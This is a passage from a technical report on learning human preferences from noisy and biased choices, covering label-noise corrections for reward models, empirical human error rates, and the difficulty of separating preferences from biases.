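| 10% | 0.19 | 1.44 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 30% | −0.44 | 2.06 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| 45% | −4.19 | 5.81 | 0.31 | 25 |
| 49% | −24.19 | 25.81 | 0.31 | 625 |

At 49%, the learner has to recover an average of 0.31 from values near −24 and 26, which takes an enormous number of labels. At 50%, the formula divides by zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a matching result for a simple class of policies, provided the training data cover the relevant features well. The policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of order

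$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping the same bound at a flip rate of 30% therefore takes 6.25 times as many comparisons as with no flips.

The negative values in the table point to another problem with the corrected loss, which keeps falling as the score gap grows. Training therefore pushes a network that can memorise individual pairs towards extreme confidence in every label, including the wrong ones. The correction works on average over many similar pairs, but developers still need a separate way to prevent memorisation.

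Overestimating the flip rate causes a similar problem, even with unlimited data. Suppose 95% of people prefer one response to another and 10% of labels are flipped, so that 86% of labels favour it. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% would infer that the true share is (0.86 − 0.20)/0.60, or 110%. No finite gap between the two scores can produce a share above 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

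### When is moderate noise harmless?

Afsharrad and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Im and Li on generalisation in preference training, which shows that models can still learn effectively from moderately noisy feedback if the data are well structured.

Reward models can absorb more wrong labels when many comparisons depend on the same feature. Suppose 100 comparisons all depend on one clear feature, such as whether a response answers the question, and each label has a 30% chance of being flipped. The chance that at least half of the labels are wrong is less than 1 in 10,000, so a model that learns one rule for the whole group will almost certainly learn the right one. If every comparison depended on a different feature, the model would have only one label for each and would get about 30% of them wrong.

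This reasoning applies only to new comparisons that resemble the training data, so it does not hold when a policy moves to unfamiliar behaviour, as the feeding robot did.

### Tested error rates and losses

The studies define noise and measure losses differently, so the table below doesn't rank the methods. Where the highest noise rate leaves nothing to learn from the labels, the table also includes a lower rate.

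| Method | What "noise" means | Highest rate tested | Loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, in the RIME tests | Flipped labels | 30% | 51% in walking, 78% in button-pressing |
| RIME | Flipped labels | 30% | 23% in walking, 20% in button-pressing, with twice the labels used at 10% |
| Batch cutting | Labels flipped within each batch | 30% | 9–21% across three tasks |
| DeBERTa reward model on HH-RLHF | Swaps added to existing errors | 50% | Accuracy falls 17.4 points, to chance (4.5 points at 30%) |
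| Ordinal reward model | Labels replaced with a random level | 100% | Accuracy falls to about chance (12 points on RewardBench at 75%) |
| Reward models in the scaling study | Labels drawn from the Boltzmann model | 33.6% wrong | Growth curve keeps its shape, but fits slightly less well |
| Reward models for robot tasks (Tien and colleagues) | Flipped labels | 10% | Test accuracy stays high, but policies do much worse |

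## How often do people choose against their own preferences?

Qiu and colleagues describe error rates of 10–60% as realistic. This range is hard to check because a choice is an error only if it goes against the chooser's own reward function, which researchers can't observe directly. They therefore compare the choice with a stand-in, such as what the person said she wanted, what she chose last time, or what other people chose. A mismatch may mean that she made a mistake or that the stand-in doesn't reflect her preferences.

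### What people say they want

Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people online to play the traveller. Each person first rated their preferences for departure time, duration, number of stops and price on five-point scales, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The researchers converted each person's ratings into a reward function, using the same five values as for their simulated travellers, and checked whether the person chose the flight with the highest reward.

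60% of choices matched the ratings, compared with 33% for random choices. About 40% of users matched in at least four of the five rounds. If every choice had the same 60% chance of matching, 34% of users would do this well by luck, so this group probably includes many people who were no more careful than the rest.

The Bayesian Assistant and the Gemma trained on its guesses were both less accurate with the real participants than with the error-free simulated travellers. This Gemma did better than both the Assistant and the Gemma trained on true choices. The original Gemma was more accurate with real people than with the simulated travellers, but it didn't improve from round to round. Most participants wanted cheap flights, so a learner could do well by guessing common tastes. When the researchers kept only the simulated travellers whose reward functions matched those of real participants,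 the original Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%, which matched its accuracy with real people.

Every learner did better with the consistent users, and the Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses increased its lead over the original. The researchers also tested the learners on 100 new sets of flights, using the ratings to determine the right answers, which removed participants' mistakes from the test but not from the choices the learners had seen. The original Gemma started ahead but got worse as it saw more choices, and the Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses finished first.

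The Assistant's usual prior assigns equal probability to preferences for expensive and cheap flights. This and its inability to allow for mistakes may partly explain its weak performance with real people. The Gemma model that outperformed it was trained on the same even mix of travellers, but it may have retained some of the original model's information about what people like.

### Why 40% disagreement is not a 40% error rate

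Four ratings can't fully describe a traveler's taste in flights. They can't show that she likes to leave at ten in the morning but dislikes both dawn and evening departures, or that she minds a stop only on short trips. Rounding also causes mismatches. If her true weights are −1 on price and −0.8 on duration, the closest available rating for each is "strongly prefer", which the researchers convert to −1.

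| Flight | Price | Duration | True reward | Reward according to her ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.82 | −1.00 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.88 | −0.90 |

She correctly chooses X, but her ratings predict Y, so the comparison counts her choice as inconsistent.

Let a be the probability that her ratings identify her true favourite. If her mistakes are unrelated to the faults in her ratings and fall evenly on the other two flights, then

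$$\text{agreement}=a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

A person's choice can match her ratings because both identify the flight she prefers, or because both identify the same wrong flight. The table shows which error rates would produce the observed 60% agreement.

| How often ratings identify the true favourite | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 70% | 18% |
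| 60% | 0% |

Under these assumptions, the error rate is at most 40%, and it could be much lower. But the experiment may have made people look more reliable than they usually are. The researchers told participants to choose in line with their ratings and required them to think for at least 30 seconds before choosing. Someone who followed a rating that misdescribed her preferences would count as consistent even though she chose against them.

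### What people choose when asked again

Another approach is to ask the same question twice, which doesn't require people to describe their preferences. Economists have long done this with lotteries. *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Orme and Hey, 1994) compared theories of risky choice using answers to 100 pairwise questions, each asked on two occasions. Agranov and Ortoleva call it a consistent finding that people often make different choices when they face the same options many times.

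Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, measured how often people give the same answer when they face the same choice again. In their first experiment, they analysed the choices of 155 people who saw 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session. Two answers from the same person to the same question matched 80.7% of the time. In the second, 28 people saw 72 other pairs 12 times over three days, and answers matched 76.0% of the time. The researchers paid participants based on the outcome of one randomly selected choice, so people had a reason to choose carefully. Spicer and colleagues also cite matching rates of 89.8% from a 2001 experiment by Hey and 79% from a 2012 study by Glöckner and Pachur.

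A reversal rate is not an error rate. If someone's preference between two options stays the same, she reverses her answer when she makes a mistake on exactly one of the two occasions. With independent mistakes, the reversal rate is

$$R=2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

A reversal rate of 19% implies an error rate of 11% if every question is equally prone to error. If the person instead tosses a coin on some questions and never errs on the rest, the error rate equals the reversal rate, 19%. Other mixtures of error rates across questions give an overall rate between 11% and 19%, as long as no question has an error rate above 50%.

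The table applies this calculation to the lottery studies and to a study of moral judgements.

| Repeated choices | Reversal rate | Implied average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hey's lotteries | 10% | 5–10% |
| Spicer and colleagues' first experiment | 19% | 11–19% |
| Glöckner and Pachur's lotteries | 21% | 12–21% |
| Spicer and colleagues' second experiment | 24% | 14–24% |
| Moral dilemmas | 14% | 8–14% |

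For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, in six scenarios. Participants answered on a seven-point scale and judged the same scenarios again six to eight days later. Between 8% and 20% switched sides, depending on the scenario. These switches averaged 3.6 points, so they weren't just small movements around the neutral midpoint.

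Counting every changed answer to a repeated question as an error can overstate the error rate. Someone who likes two options equally may pick a different one each time without making a mistake. People may also change their minds between answers, in which case both answers could be right when they give them.

It can also understate the error rate, because someone who makes the same mistake twice looks consistent. In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, people became more consistent with practice but chose the gamble with the higher average payoff slightly less often. They increasingly favoured the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. They may have disliked risk, or they may have adopted a shortcut that sometimes went against their preferences. Either could produce consistent choices. The researchers had also excluded people who often chose a clearly inferior gamble, which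 removed some of the least careful participants.

### Changing one's mind about who should get a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tried to separate random variation from real changes of mind. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

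Participants departed from their own most common answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. This is closer to an error rate than to a reversal rate, which is how often two answers to the same question differ. An error rate of 20% would produce a reversal rate of 32%. But the 6–20% figure understates errors on hard questions, because the most common answer counts as the person's preference even if it was only slightly more common. Someone who answered the same question six times by tossing a coin would appear to depart from her preference only 34% of the time on average.

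Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Some people came to rely on fewer features, which could reflect a considered change of view or a way to save effort. Others varied without a clear trend, perhaps because their attention fluctuated.

Reversals caused by independent slips should be as common after an hour as after a week, whereas reversals caused by changing preferences should become more common with time. Spicer and colleagues also found that choices matched less often when more trials separated them. Some reversals may therefore come from changing preferences, although people may also have remembered and repeated their recent answers.

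A learner should average out random slips, but if someone's preferences have changed, it should give their recent choices more weight. Keswani and colleagues found that models' error rates were 5–16% higher for people with unstable answers and unstable session models than for stable people.

### What other people choose

Datasets for training language models often contain only one label per comparison, so researchers can't measure how often an annotator would reverse her choice. They can instead ask someone else to judge the same pair. Wu had 50 people each judge 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset of AI assistants' responses used in Wu's label-swapping tests. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Wu also reports that the dataset's creators agreed with its annotators 63% of the time.

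If every pair has one right answer and both judges err equally often, the repetition formula also applies to disagreements between people. An agreement rate of 63% then implies an error rate of about 25%, and 56.1% implies about 33%.

But the same agreement rates could arise without any mistakes. Suppose three-quarters of people prefer a brief answer to a particular question and a quarter prefer a detailed one. If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, two random people will agree 62.5% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels would learn to favour brevity, but the minority's choices would not be errors.

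Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels are wrong. If that is right and all the remaining disagreement came from the new judges' mistakes, those judges would have erred about 42% of the time. It seems more likely that much of the disagreement came from differences of opinion or from pairs whose options were about equally good. Wu cites earlier research in which annotators' preferences diverged on over 30% of examples, for systematic rather than random reasons.

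On four of the 20 pairs, Wu also secretly showed participants the response they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to detect 91% of these swaps. The swaps happened after people had chosen, so this figure isn't an error rate for their choices, but it suggests that some of them had no settled preference between the responses. If people form a preference only when someone asks, there may be no earlier reward function for their choice to contradict.

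### When the right answer is known

Researchers can control for differences in values by giving everyone the same goal and scoring their choices against it. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues that observed human error rates of 12–37% in preference-based reinforcement learning, where people compare the behaviour of robots or other agents.

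These rates can overstate carelessness. Someone who misunderstands the goal, or who can't see a detail that the scoring rule rewards, will give wrong answers even if she chooses carefully. Scores on an assigned goal may also be a poor measure of how carefully people choose for themselves.

Chhan and colleagues propose a way to distinguish mistakes from different values when several people label the same pairs. A careless person's disagreements with the majority should be scattered, while people who share a minority view should disagree with the majority on the same pairs. The method looks for these patterns in how people's answers vary together and gives more weight to people who appear more reliable. It assumes most of the group shares one goal. In simulated crowds with individual error rates mainly between 15% and 40%, it usually produced better labels than a majority vote when people differed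 widely in reliability.

The method needs a record of who gave each label. Chhan and colleagues note that public preference datasets typically lack either this record or multiple labels for each pair. If either is missing, a developer who sees a 37% disagreement rate can't tell how much of it to treat as error.

### Which simulated error rates are realistic?

The lottery studies imply that people err in roughly 5–24% of choices between two options. If these errors come from picking at random, the equivalent range for the three-flight simulations is about 7–32%, because a random pick is more likely to be wrong when there are more options. This is consistent with the human flight experiment, where the error rate was probably no higher than 40%.

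The evidence therefore supports error rates from 10% to about 40%, the lower part of Qiu and colleagues' range, and is strongest between 10% and 30%. An average of 60% is hard to reconcile with their data. A traveller who errs 60% of the time picks her favourite flight in only 40% of rounds, so even ratings that described her perfectly would match only 40% of her choices. The participants' ratings matched 60%. Some individuals may still err 60% of the time, and many people may do so on very difficult questions.

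Many reward-model tests use a 30% error rate, which is high but plausible for comparisons between two outputs or behaviours. It is within the 12–37% range and close to the rates we would get from the HH-RLHF agreement figures if every disagreement were a mistake. The tests with half the labels swapped help find where learning fails, but none of these studies suggests that people's choices are usually that uninformative.

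The Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses was still more robust than the Assistant throughout the narrower range of 10–40%. But simulated travellers with a realistic average error rate can still make mistakes in a different pattern from real people. Qiu and colleagues' travellers erred as often on easy choices as on hard ones, whereas real people changed their answers more often when the kidney comparisons involved more trade-offs.

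## What changes when mistakes follow a pattern?

A noise-aware learner can average out random mistakes with more data because they point in different directions. When mistakes follow a pattern, they all bias the estimate the same way, so more data only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

Suppose the traveller who values an hour at $50 books on a website that prints any surcharge above $35 in red. The red puts her off, so she refuses every $40 offer, although accepting would leave her $10 better off. She chooses correctly at $20, $60 and $80. If the four prices come up equally often, she makes a mistake 25% of the time.

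A learner that assumes a 20% error rate copes well with random errors at that rate. After 20 answers about $40, five of them wrong, it favours $50 over $30 by about a million to 1. But on the red website all 20 answers are wrong, and it favours $30 by about a trillion to 1. Her answers fit $30 perfectly, so the learner also predicts her future choices perfectly. The guarantees for random error don't apply because she is always wrong on this question, and they require her to be right more often than wrong on every question.

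### The smoker who wants to quit

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that allows only for random error infers that she likes smoking. It correctly predicts that she will smoke tomorrow, but it is wrong about what she values.

Their remedy is to infer biases and preferences together. They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward that arrives after a delay d by 1/(1 + λd), where λ is the strength of the discounting. Suppose a diner sets out for a vegetarian café six steps away and passes a doughnut shop after three. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and the café meal is worth 12 a step after arrival. With λ = 1:

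| | Doughnut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, undiscounted | 4 | 12 |
| Value to her at the start | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Value to her at the doughnut shop's door | 7 | 2.4 |

Evans and colleagues call a diner *naive* if she sets off for the café without foreseeing that she will change her mind and get a doughnut instead. A *sophisticated* diner expects this and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

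Their learner keeps probabilities for every combination of reward function U, beliefs b, type of planner Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), discounting strength λ and rationality coefficient β:

$$P(U,b,Y,\lambda,\beta\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid U,b,Y,\lambda,\beta)\,P(U,b,Y,\lambda,\beta)$$

In one test, a simulated diner ate doughnuts two times out of three and took the long route to the café the other time. A model that allowed for temptation assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A version without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the detour to random error. The 59% figure rose when the researchers changed the prior to make very noisy choices less probable. Allowing for a lot of random error keeps a model from reading too much into occasional slips, but it also makes it easier for the model to mistake a pattern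 for noise.

Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so they were close to evenly split. Agreeing with human judges also doesn't prove that a model is accurate. False beliefs could also explain a diner's route. She might take the long one to reach a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed.

### How wrong can the model of behaviour be?

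No list of biases will be complete, so a learner's model of behaviour will always be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much this matters. Their learner assumes that people behave according to a model π̃ and picks the reward function θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable. The person actually follows π* and has the reward function θ*. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures the gap between real and assumed behaviour in a situation s:

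$$D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)=\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)}$$

It is zero when the two agree. (For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.)

Their discouraging theorem concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. Take any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance η above zero. Some possible person then satisfies both of these conditions:

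$$\sup_{\theta,s}D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)<\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2>\tfrac12\sup_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$$

Her behaviour differs from the model by less than η in every situation and under every reward function, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. Each recorded action is also the one she was most likely to take.

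In the proof, a hypothetical person has a reward function far from the inferred one and is unusually likely to act within a tiny interval around each recorded action. The intervals are too narrow to affect the divergence much, but they contain all the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall exactly at the recorded actions. Even such a person would rarely act inside intervals that narrow, so the dataset itself would be improbable.

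Their encouraging theorem requires both models to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward weights. For some constant c above zero, every action must satisfy

$$\ln\pi(a\mid s;\theta')\le\ln\pi(a\mid s;\theta)+\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(a\mid s;\theta)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)-\frac c2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

If you plot an action's log-probability against a reward weight, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. It can have only one peak, so an action that loses favour as the weight rises can't regain it as the weight rises further. Under this condition,

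$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\;\mathbb E_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand side averages the divergence over the situations the person encounters, using her true reward function. Halving the average divergence halves the bound on the expected squared error.

With unlimited data, the inferred reward function maximizes the average log-likelihood. Because its curvature is at least c, the true reward function's average log-likelihood is lower by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two reward functions. This gap can't exceed the divergence, since no model can predict her actions better than her real probabilities do. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

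The condition can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the curve has two peaks. The condition fails even for a Boltzmann traveller choosing among three flights, each described by four features. For any single set of flights, some changes to her weights leave all three choice probabilities unchanged. Varying the sets can restore the curvature on average, which is enough for the argument above.

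The theorem also helps little in the smoker's case. Suppose she smokes on 95% of days, while the assumed model gives someone who wants to quit a 5% chance of smoking. The divergence is then about 2.6, compared with 0.02 if the model had given a 90% chance. The bound is useful only when the learner's model is already nearly right about people with her preferences.

In a test with real behaviour, ten people steered a simulated lunar lander towards a landing pad. They tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then estimated the pad's position using a series of assumed player models that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The estimates improved as the assumed model became more human. However, the unknown reward was a single number, which is much simpler than a person's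 values.

### A known bias can reveal more than perfect choices

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a bias can make preferences easier to infer if the learner knows the kind of bias. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares about speed, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges normally.

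The learner had to identify the right one of four candidate reward functions, which takes two bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead supplied less than 0.01 bits, those who planned five steps ahead supplied 0.8, and those who planned three steps ahead supplied about 1.

Chan and colleagues also simulated eight departures from perfect choice, including Boltzmann noise, in small, randomly generated decision problems. At the most informative strength tested, every departure except a distorted sense of gains and losses revealed more about preferences than optimal behaviour did. These results show what a learner could gain if it had the right model of the errors, but they don't measure how well existing learners do with real people.

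A learner that mistakes a systematic bias for random error can infer the wrong preferences. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice another one further away. A Boltzmann learner assumes that she compared the two, and infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or even more. In the random problems, treating biased people as Boltzmann choosers with β = 10 could make the learner's inferences worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to each person can reduce the harm for some biases.

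An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A learner that assumed the wrong strength of short-sightedness, or the wrong formula for it, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

### Patterned mistakes in training labels

Filters for wrong labels have a similar problem. RIME, the filter from Cheng and colleagues, treats a label as suspect when the reward model assigns it a very low probability. That works for random flips, many of which fall on pairs the model predicts confidently. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on flips that depend on what the teacher is comparing. They write the probability of a flip as N(τ<sub>1</sub>, τ<sub>2</sub>), a function of the two clips of behaviour that is constant when flips are random.

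One of their patterns flips the labels on the pairs that the reward model is least able to separate. If the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being better, a wrong label has a loss of only 0.69. RIME's cut-off was 2.35 with the settings in the earlier example, so it would treat that label as correct.

The table shows the total reward that robots earned with RIME when 30% of labels were wrong.

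| Which labels are wrong | Two-legged walking | Running | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs the reward model can't separate | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that are both similar and hard to separate | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Pairs that differ in the forces on the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |

All four patterns did more harm than random flips in running and four-legged walking, but none did in two-legged walking. A pattern can do little harm if it concentrates errors where they matter little, such as on pairs of similar clips. These usually have similar rewards, so a wrong label distorts the reward model only slightly. Each figure averages only five runs, and the standard deviations were often above 100.

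Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no explicit protection against wrong labels, including PEBBLE. RIME came first in 6% of the running tests, 37% of the two-legged walking tests and 44% of the four-legged ones, and it sometimes came last. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so only the running result is clearly bad for RIME.

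The pattern of the errors doesn't fully explain RIME's poor results. With 30% random flips in two-legged walking, RIME scored 363 and PEBBLE 535, the reverse of their order in Cheng and colleagues' own tests. The experiments show that a method that handles random flips well may still fail on patterned ones, but they don't show that filtering is generally worse than not filtering.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as teachers. On a task that involves balancing a pole, a small model got 46% of its labels wrong, mostly on pairs of images that looked alike. The program trained on those labels scored −201, far better than the −2,237 it scored with random errors at the same rate. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, but the program trained on its labels scored −158, worse than the −22 it scored with random errors. They ran the larger model only once.

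### Noise in the answer or in the preference

Even random variation has different effects depending on where it enters a decision. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who choose between two cases, such as two patients who need a kidney. Each case has a list of features x, and each person has a list of weights w.

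With noise in the answer, the weights stay fixed and a random error e disturbs the final comparison. The person chooses x over x′ when

$$w\cdot(x-x')+e>0,\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

With noise in the preference, the person draws new weights for every question, scattered around an average w*:

$$w\sim\mathcal N\!\left(w^*,\ \tfrac{\sigma^2}{d}I\right)$$

where d is the number of features and I is the identity matrix, which makes the weights vary independently.

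The researchers compared a Bayesian learner that picks the most informative question with one that asks questions at random. When the noise was in the answers, the first learner was more accurate, even at high noise levels. With σ = 2, the advantage appeared after about 20 questions. When the noise was in the preferences, the two learners did about equally well at almost every noise level.

The formulas suggest why. Noise in the answer stays the same size whatever the options are, so a learner can get reliable answers by asking about very different cases. Unstable weights disturb the comparison by a typical amount of

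$$\frac{\sigma\,\|x-x'\|}{\sqrt d}$$

which grows with the differences between the cases. Doubling every difference doubles both the reward gap and the noise, so the answer is no more reliable than before.

However, part of the contrast comes from how many errors the noise causes. With ten features that each range from 1 to 10, σ = 2 produces an error rate of roughly 8% when the noise is in the answer and 26% when it is in the preference.

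If the weights vary around a fixed average, the person is still right more often than wrong on every question, so enough data will reveal that average. A lasting change in the weights is harder to handle. Keswani and colleagues also simulated people with ten features who switched to new preferences after 20 or 30 questions. After the switch, learners that picked their own questions did no better than learners that asked random ones, and sometimes did worse, because they chose questions based on outdated answers.

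### Options the person never considered

A learner can also misread a good choice if it is wrong about which alternatives the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who notices only an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger bag, so it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

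Suppose the thrifty traveller from the start of the report never scrolls down to A, the cheap flight, and picks C over B because C is the better of the two for her. A Boltzmann learner with β = 5 and even prior odds gives "thrifty" a probability of 68% if it models her choice as one between B and C only. If it models the choice as one among all three flights, it gives "hurried" 60%, because a thrifty traveller would have taken A. In that second case, ten such choices raise the odds in favour of "hurried" to about 55 to 1.

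Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch between the options a simulated person considered and those the robot assumed. They measured regret against a robot that knew the real options. Average regret was highest, at 2.06, when the person's and the robot's lists each contained options missing from the other and the best option was only on the robot's list. It was 0.23 when the robot's list included all of the person's options plus some extra ones, including the best option. If the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

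Some mismatches do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from the robot's list as from their own and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse. They suggest that robots err on the side of assuming a long list. That advice fails in the peanut shopper's case, because the extra option on the robot's list was better than the one she bought.

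### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more general objection. Several accounts explain the smoker's behaviour equally well:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To quit | She gives in to temptation |
| To smoke | She does what is best for her |
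| Nothing in particular | She smokes whatever her preferences are |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns preferences into behaviour a *planner*, p. A planner and a reward function R together explain a person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is a complete description of that behaviour. They prove that every reward function can explain the behaviour when paired with some planner, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, since the result already assumes the learner knows her behaviour perfectly.

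Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that choosing the simplest makes the right explanation harder to find. An account in which the smoker has no preferences needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account must also specify how strong each of her biases is. The claim that the realistic account is more complex is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

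A second part of the argument doesn't depend on that conjecture. Any explanation (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The mirror image predicts the same behaviour and takes only slightly longer to describe. A learner that gave the two equal weight would average R and −R to zero, which gives no basis for recommending any action.

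Even random error creates this ambiguity when there are only two options, and learners resolve it by assuming that people choose the option they prefer more often than not. That assumption seems safe for slips of the finger, but it may not hold for the smoker.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that extra assumptions can solve the problem. They call them *normative assumptions* because these concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. Observation alone can't supply them, but people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. Evans and colleagues' learner relies on such assumptions. It allows for only a few kinds of planner, so the diner's detour can count as evidence of temptation. If none of those planners has her actual bias, the learner may attribute its effects to her preferences instead.

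Researchers could also learn the planner by assigning people known goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. But someone pretending to want to quit smoking feels no craving, so an assigned goal would not show how craving biases choices. Hong and colleagues report that, in a 2019 study, Shah and others tried to learn biases from behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

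Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues recommend this in their study of repeated kidney decisions, because they found it hard to tell from choices alone whether a person was tired or had really changed her mind.

Reasons would also help with the smoker, since she says she wants to quit. But her words are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them as much as to her smoking. A learner that trusts her words over her actions is still making an assumption, though many people would find it easier to accept than the assumption that she smokes because she wants to.
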